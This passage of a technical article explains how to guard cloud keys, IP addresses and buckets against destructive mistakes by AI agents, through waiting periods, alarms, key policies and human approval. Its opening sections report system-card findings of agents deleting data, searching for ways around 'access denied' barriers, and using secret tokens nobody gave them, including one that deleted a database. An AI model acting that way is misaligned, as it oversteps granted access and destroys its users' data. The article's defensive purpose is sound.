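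In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. But Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes takes such actions to achieve what the user wants, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware of overstepping at the time.

*GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's system card for an earlier coding model, reports that the company's coding agents were more likely to destroy data when the user had edited the same files while they were working. OpenAI therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. According to OwnYourAI, which reproduces the results, the score for avoiding destructive actions was 0.76 for the previous model and 0.88 after this training. These results concern files and code on a developer's machine, where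 a mistake may destroy a day's work, and are weak evidence about cloud resources.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports tests of office tasks in a browser or on a computer. OpenAI made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, though each could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When the models also had a policy on when to ask the user for approval, as they have by default for customers, the rate was 0.0% for both.

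A rate of 0.0% does not rule out rare failures. If none of a test's n runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 500 runs, that is 0.6%. OpenAI lists these rates without the number of runs.

A much larger test used 54,218 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. For each one, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had both models generate the next turn. A language model simulated the computer systems' replies, so nothing real could be lost. A monitoring program looked for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%).

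At these rates, the chance of at least one flag in n tasks is

1 − (1 − rate)^n.

For a company that gives an agent 1,000 such tasks, the chance of at least one flag is 74% with Sol and 47% with Astra. The chance of a destructive deletion is lower, because the flags also cover other behavior, including disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive data. Tasks and permissions will also differ outside OpenAI. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test on 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This could have made Astra more careful than it would be in real use, but the gap between the models stayed about the same when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned this.

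Another OpenAI test is relevant to the rules that require a caller to take another step first. The models encountered a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and OpenAI recorded whether they looked for a way around it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. Still, an agent that tends to look for ways around barriers may well respond to a "bucket not empty" error by emptying the bucket.

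In the simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. This behavior matters for the single-call test because the agent at PocketOS also used a token that nobody had given it, and that token let it delete the database.

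## What makes a waiting period effective against an agent's mistake?

A waiting period saves a key only if somebody learns of the scheduled deletion in time and has permission to cancel it. A longer wait raises U in the recovery condition, D + R < U, but doesn't help an owner who notices nothing until the key is gone. Customers can set alarms to detect the deletion sooner, which shortens D, stop callers from choosing a short U, and withhold the most dangerous permissions from agents. Released addresses and bucket names mostly have no such waiting period, so their owners have to add any delay before the release or deletion call is made.

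### Alarms on the request and alarms on use

The earliest possible warning comes from the log entry that AWS writes when someone schedules a key for deletion. Tenable's *4.7 Ensure disabling or scheduled deletion of customer created CMKs is monitored*, a copy of a security benchmark, gives a log filter for the DisableKey and ScheduleKeyDeletion calls, to which the customer can attach an alarm. The team in the earlier example took five days to notice a mistake and three to respond. With this alarm, it could have cancelled the deletion on about the third day, in time even for a 7-day wait.

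AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains how to set up a second kind of alarm, which goes off only when a program tries to use a key that is pending deletion. The attempt to encrypt or decrypt fails, and AWS logs an error. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, finds the error in the log and sends an email. The email contains only a notice that the alarm has changed state, so the recipient has to search the log for the key and the failed operation. CloudWatch sends the email only when the alarm switches on, so if one key's errors keep it on, errors from a second key may not trigger another email.

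An alarm on the request goes off for every deletion. If one deletion in 100 is a mistake, 99 of every 100 emails are about intended deletions, and people may stop reading them. An alarm on use goes off less often and gives the owner a reason to cancel, but it can come too late or not at all. The table assumes a 30-day wait.

| What depends on the key | Next request to the KMS | Does an alarm on use go off in time? |
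|---|---|---|
| A web service that decrypts records all day | Within seconds | Yes |
| A disk attached to a running machine | When somebody next attaches it | Only if that happens within 30 days |
| A report that runs every 91 days | Up to 91 days later | About one time in three |
| Outsiders encrypting with a copy of the public key | Never | Only if the owner tries to decrypt something |

An alarm on the request goes off in all four cases, so it makes sense to set up both.

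Google Cloud customers can create an alert on requests to schedule a key version for destruction. Google Cloud's *Using Cloud Monitoring with Cloud KMS* warns that this alert resolves itself while the version is still scheduled for destruction, which sends the customer a second email. Someone who reads only that email could easily think a colleague has restored the key. Google logs destruction requests automatically, but an alert on key use works only if the customer has turned on a separate type of log.

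A customer can also subscribe to the wrong event. AWS's *Monitor KMS keys with Amazon EventBridge* lists the notices that KMS sends to AWS's event service. The one about deletion reports that AWS has already deleted the key, so a customer who relies on it learns of the mistake too late. AWS's Security Hub, which checks accounts against a list of security rules, is more useful because it flags a key that is still scheduled for deletion. The check runs when the key's state changes, and AWS rates the finding "critical".

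AWS also describes a setup that automatically cancels every scheduled deletion and notifies the customer. This cuts R to almost nothing, but customers have to turn the setup off when they do want to delete a key. After a cancellation, somebody still has to read the notice and enable the key, and any database that depends on the key stays down until they do.

### Setting a minimum wait

Suppose an agent schedules a key for deletion on 23 December with a 7-day wait, and the office is closed until 4 January. AWS deletes the key around 30 December, before anyone has read the alarm emails. With a 30-day wait, the staff would have until 22 January to cancel the deletion.

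AWS customers can prevent the short wait with a condition in the key's policy. This statement rejects any request for less than 30 days:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"NumericLessThan":
    {"kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays": "30"}}
}
```

The star after "Principal" applies the rule to every caller, including administrators. AWS's example is looser and rejects waits of 21 days or less. Either way, anyone who can edit the key's policy can remove the statement and then request a 7-day wait. A company can put a similar rule in a service control policy, which covers whole accounts and which those accounts' administrators can't change.

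Google Cloud customers can set a minimum waiting period of 7, 15, 30, 60, 90 or 120 days for a whole organisation (*Control key version destruction*). The minimum applies only to new keys, so an existing key with a 24-hour wait keeps it. Changing the minimum requires a role for managing organisation policies, which an agent that looks after keys does not need.

A second Google policy requires the customer to disable a key version before scheduling its destruction, but it doesn't specify how long the version must stay disabled. If an agent with permission to do both had its destroy call rejected, it could disable the version and send the call again a second later, before anything that still uses the key had time to fail. Google suggests giving no user both permissions, which makes the policy much stronger. Google's standard administrator role includes both, so the customer has to create custom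 roles to separate them.

### Blocking the deletion of recently used keys

On 27 April 2026, AWS (2026) announced that it records when each key was last used. It also announced a condition, kms:TrailingDaysWithoutKeyUsage, that lets a policy reject a request to delete or disable a recently used key. In AWS's example, that means a key used within the past 90 days.

The rule would stop an agent that mistakes a busy production key for a test key, however broad its permissions are, unless it can edit the policy. This is a better safeguard than the warning on AWS's website, because an agent that calls the API directly doesn't get that warning. The warning shows when each selected key was last used and how many of the keys have seen recent use.

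For a key that nobody has used since tracking began, AWS counts the days from the start of tracking or from the key's creation, whichever is later. Tracking began on 23 April 2026 in most regions, so before 24 April 2027 no key there can exceed the 365-day limit suggested on AWS's security blog. Until then, a policy with that limit stops the customer from deleting or disabling any key it covers, including one that nobody has used for ten years. With a 90-day limit, this problem ended in July 2026.

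The rule can also delay the security team in an emergency. If an intruder is decrypting files with a key, the quickest response is to disable the key, but the intruder's use counts as recent use, so the team has to edit the policy first. A customer can avoid this by applying the rule only to ScheduleKeyDeletion.

A key that has passed the limit may still be needed, for instance by an attached disk or an old backup. AWS tracks the use of each copy of a multi-Region key separately, so a replica that a company keeps for disaster recovery looks idle even if the primary is in constant use. The usage record can also lag by up to an hour, according to AWS. If someone uses a long-idle key at 9:00 to open an archive, a request to delete the key at 9:30 might still succeed.

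The count only includes successful operations. If a team disables a key and a program tries to use it every night, every attempt fails and the count keeps rising, so the rule eventually allows the deletion even though the program needs the key. AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage* therefore tells customers to disable a key first and search the log for "DisabledException", the error these attempts cause. The alarm on pending keys doesn't detect that error, so customers who disable keys need another filter.

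The last-use rule and the alarm on use both miss an attached disk, so neither replaces a search for disks and snapshots that depend on the key.

### Separating the permissions

| Right | AWS KMS key | Google Cloud key version | Azure key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the deletion | Schedule | Destroy | Delete |
| Choose a shorter wait for an existing key | Cancel and schedule again, unless a policy forbids it | Nobody | Nobody |
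| End the wait at once | Nobody | Nobody | Purge, if purge protection is off |
| Undo the deletion | Cancel, then enable | Restore, then enable | Recover |

The right to undo a deletion is the safest one to share. Whoever is on call at night should be able to cancel a deletion and re-enable the key, but doesn't need to be able to schedule a deletion. If that person cancels one by mistake, the company still has a key it wanted to destroy and can schedule the deletion again the next day. The delay does matter if an intruder could use the key in the meantime.

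Few people need the right to purge, and an agent that cleans up unused resources shouldn't have it.

Somebody has to separate the right to schedule deletions from the right to cancel them. AWS's *Control access to key deletion* notes that any identity with full administrator access, or full access to KMS, already has both. Its sample policy for key administrators also grants both, along with every KMS call that begins with "Put" or "Delete". The "Put" calls include the one for editing the key's policy, so the administrator can remove a minimum wait. The "Delete" calls include the one for deleting imported key material, which has no waiting period and which neither of the two conditions covers.

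AWS also lets a policy treat agents differently from people in some cases. AWS runs servers through which agents can call its API using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. AWS marks requests that come through these servers, and a policy can check for the mark. In AWS's example, agents can read files in S3 but can't delete them, even if the employee they work for is allowed to.

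The mark appears only on requests that go through AWS's own MCP servers. A company that runs its own MCP server has to label the agent's sessions itself. An agent that finds an access key in a file and uses it directly, much as the agent at PocketOS did with a Railway token, would presumably send a request with neither the mark nor the label. Giving the agent an identity with few permissions and keeping other credentials out of its reach is therefore more reliable than a rule that has to recognise agents.

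### Letting the agent disable keys

An agent that tidies up keys can do most of its job by disabling them instead of deleting them. Disabling the wrong key causes the same outage as scheduling it for deletion, but a disabled key will still exist a year later even if nobody notices the mistake.

This suggests a simple division of work at AWS:

1. The agent may disable a key that has been idle for more than 90 days, and a policy blocks it from disabling any other.
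2. The key stays disabled for at least 120 days, while somebody watches the log for failed attempts.
3. A person checks for disks, snapshots and archives, and then schedules the key for deletion with a 30-day wait.

A quarterly report would fail during the second step, and the owner could enable the key within minutes. A yearly task may well not run in those 120 days, so the person in the third step still has to ask about it.

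Disabling a key can do lasting harm in some services. Bigtable deletes its data after 30 days without a key, and a stopped RDS database can't restart after seven days without one. The agent should not have permission to disable keys that protect these services. For other keys, the worst the agent can do with one call is cause an outage, which the company can end by re-enabling the key.

The company still pays for disabled keys, and they still count towards its quota. AWS gives both as reasons to delete keys, so a company with thousands of unused keys will eventually want to delete them.

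### What human approval adds

An agent that asks to delete a key usually has a reason, which may sound convincing even when it is wrong. Grigorev let his agent run the command that deleted DataTalks.Club because its explanation seemed logical. If the person approving a request reads only the agent's explanation, they will probably repeat its mistake.

A person is useful when they know something the agent can't look up. They may remember that an auditor will ask for the 2023 archive, or that a partner has the company's IP address on an allowlist. The request should therefore go to somebody who knows the resource. It should also include facts a program has taken from the provider's records, such as the exact identifier, the date of last use, the disks and snapshots that depend on the key, and the DNS records that point to the address.

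Suppose again, with invented numbers, that one deletion in 100 is a mistake and that the approver catches four mistakes in five. One deletion in 500 would then be both mistaken and approved. If the alarms and the waiting period catch nine in ten of those, one in 5,000 becomes permanent. This calculation only works if the two checks fail for different reasons. When a key encrypts an attached disk, they may fail for the same reason, because the approver sees no recent use of the key and then nothing breaks during the waiting period. For such keys, the rate of permanent mistakes could stay close to one in 100.

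Approval requests have the same weakness as alarms triggered by deletion requests, because most of them concern correct deletions. Someone who has approved 200 in a row won't read the next one carefully. It would be better for the agent to ask for approval only when an action might not be reversible or can be reversed only for a limited time, and to disable idle keys without asking.

The API should also enforce the approval. If an agent has permission to delete and is only instructed to ask first, it can mistakenly delete without asking. With Google's split permissions, the agent can disable a key version but only a person can destroy it, so the person's API call is the approval.

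### Retiring an address, a bucket and a DNS record

Nobody can add a waiting period to an address after its release. The owner can create one before releasing it, by disconnecting the address from everything that uses it and keeping it for a while. U is then as long as the owner likes.

Suppose a company is closing an old reporting service. The DNS record for reports.example.com points to the Elastic IP address 203.0.113.3 and has a time to live (TTL) of 24 hours. Customers download finished reports from an S3 bucket with the global name "acme-reports". The service also sends data to two partners that allowlist its IP address.

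| Date | DNS record | Address | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Save a copy and shorten the TTL to 5 minutes | Ask the partners to remove it from their allowlists | Copy the files and correct every known link |
| 3 June | Delete the record | Keep it on a running server and log who connects | Block requests and log the attempts |
| 1 October | Nothing left to do | Release it, or keep it | Empty it and keep the name |

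By 3 June, every resolver that follows the TTL has dropped its 24-hour copy of the record. When the company deletes the record, visitors stop arriving within about five minutes. If the company had released the address on the same day without shortening the TTL, some visitors could have reached its next holder for up to 24 hours. If it had released the address before deleting the record, visitors would have kept reaching the next holder until somebody noticed.

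Until 1 October, the company can undo everything by restoring the record and unblocking the bucket. The 120 days are long enough for a program that runs quarterly to fail and its owner to complain.

Automated scanners connect to every public address, so the logs will never show zero traffic. The company should look for connections from known customers and for requests that mention reports.example.com. Programs with the address typed directly into their code will also appear in the logs, since deleting the DNS record doesn't affect them.

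An allowlist entry doesn't show up in the logs, because it lets traffic from the address into the partner's network and sends nothing back. The company can only find out by asking its partners. If one partner hasn't replied by October, the company can keep the address, which costs a little every month, or release it and accept that a stranger who later gets the address may get through that partner's firewall.

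The bucket is easier to decide, because the company can keep its name at almost no cost.

An agent could carry out the steps in June, since the company can reverse them all. The release in October should require a person, or a permission that covers only that address. The company should also label the address and the bucket with the reason for keeping them. Otherwise, another agent looking for idle resources in July might release the address and end the waiting period early.

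### The costs of waiting

Long delays usually cost little. Google doesn't bill for destroyed key versions, so a 120-day wait could add as much as four months of fees for each one. An address costs more to keep than a bucket name, and a company that holds hundreds of retired addresses will notice the expense. It can release the addresses it used only for tests and hold the ones partners relied on for longer.

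Waiting periods also keep the names of deleted resources out of use, as with Azure's test vaults. A company can give each test vault a new name and also shorten the minimum waiting period for all its test systems. Google recommends shorter minimums where a mistaken deletion would do less harm, and longer ones for production data.

The strongest objection to a long wait is that it can conflict with legal duties to erase data. With a 120-day wait and Google's 45 days for removing the key material, the last copy of a key may survive for 165 days after the request. A company that erases personal data by destroying its key may not be able to justify that delay. Google's minimum wait doesn't stop someone from creating a key with a longer wait than the law allows.

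As with Azure vaults, the company can separate the keys for data it must delete and give them a short waiting period, so that it doesn't keep them too long. No agent should have access to these keys. But the law requires some other data to be kept, and destroying its key too early would break that duty. A company with both kinds of data therefore can't protect them with the same key.
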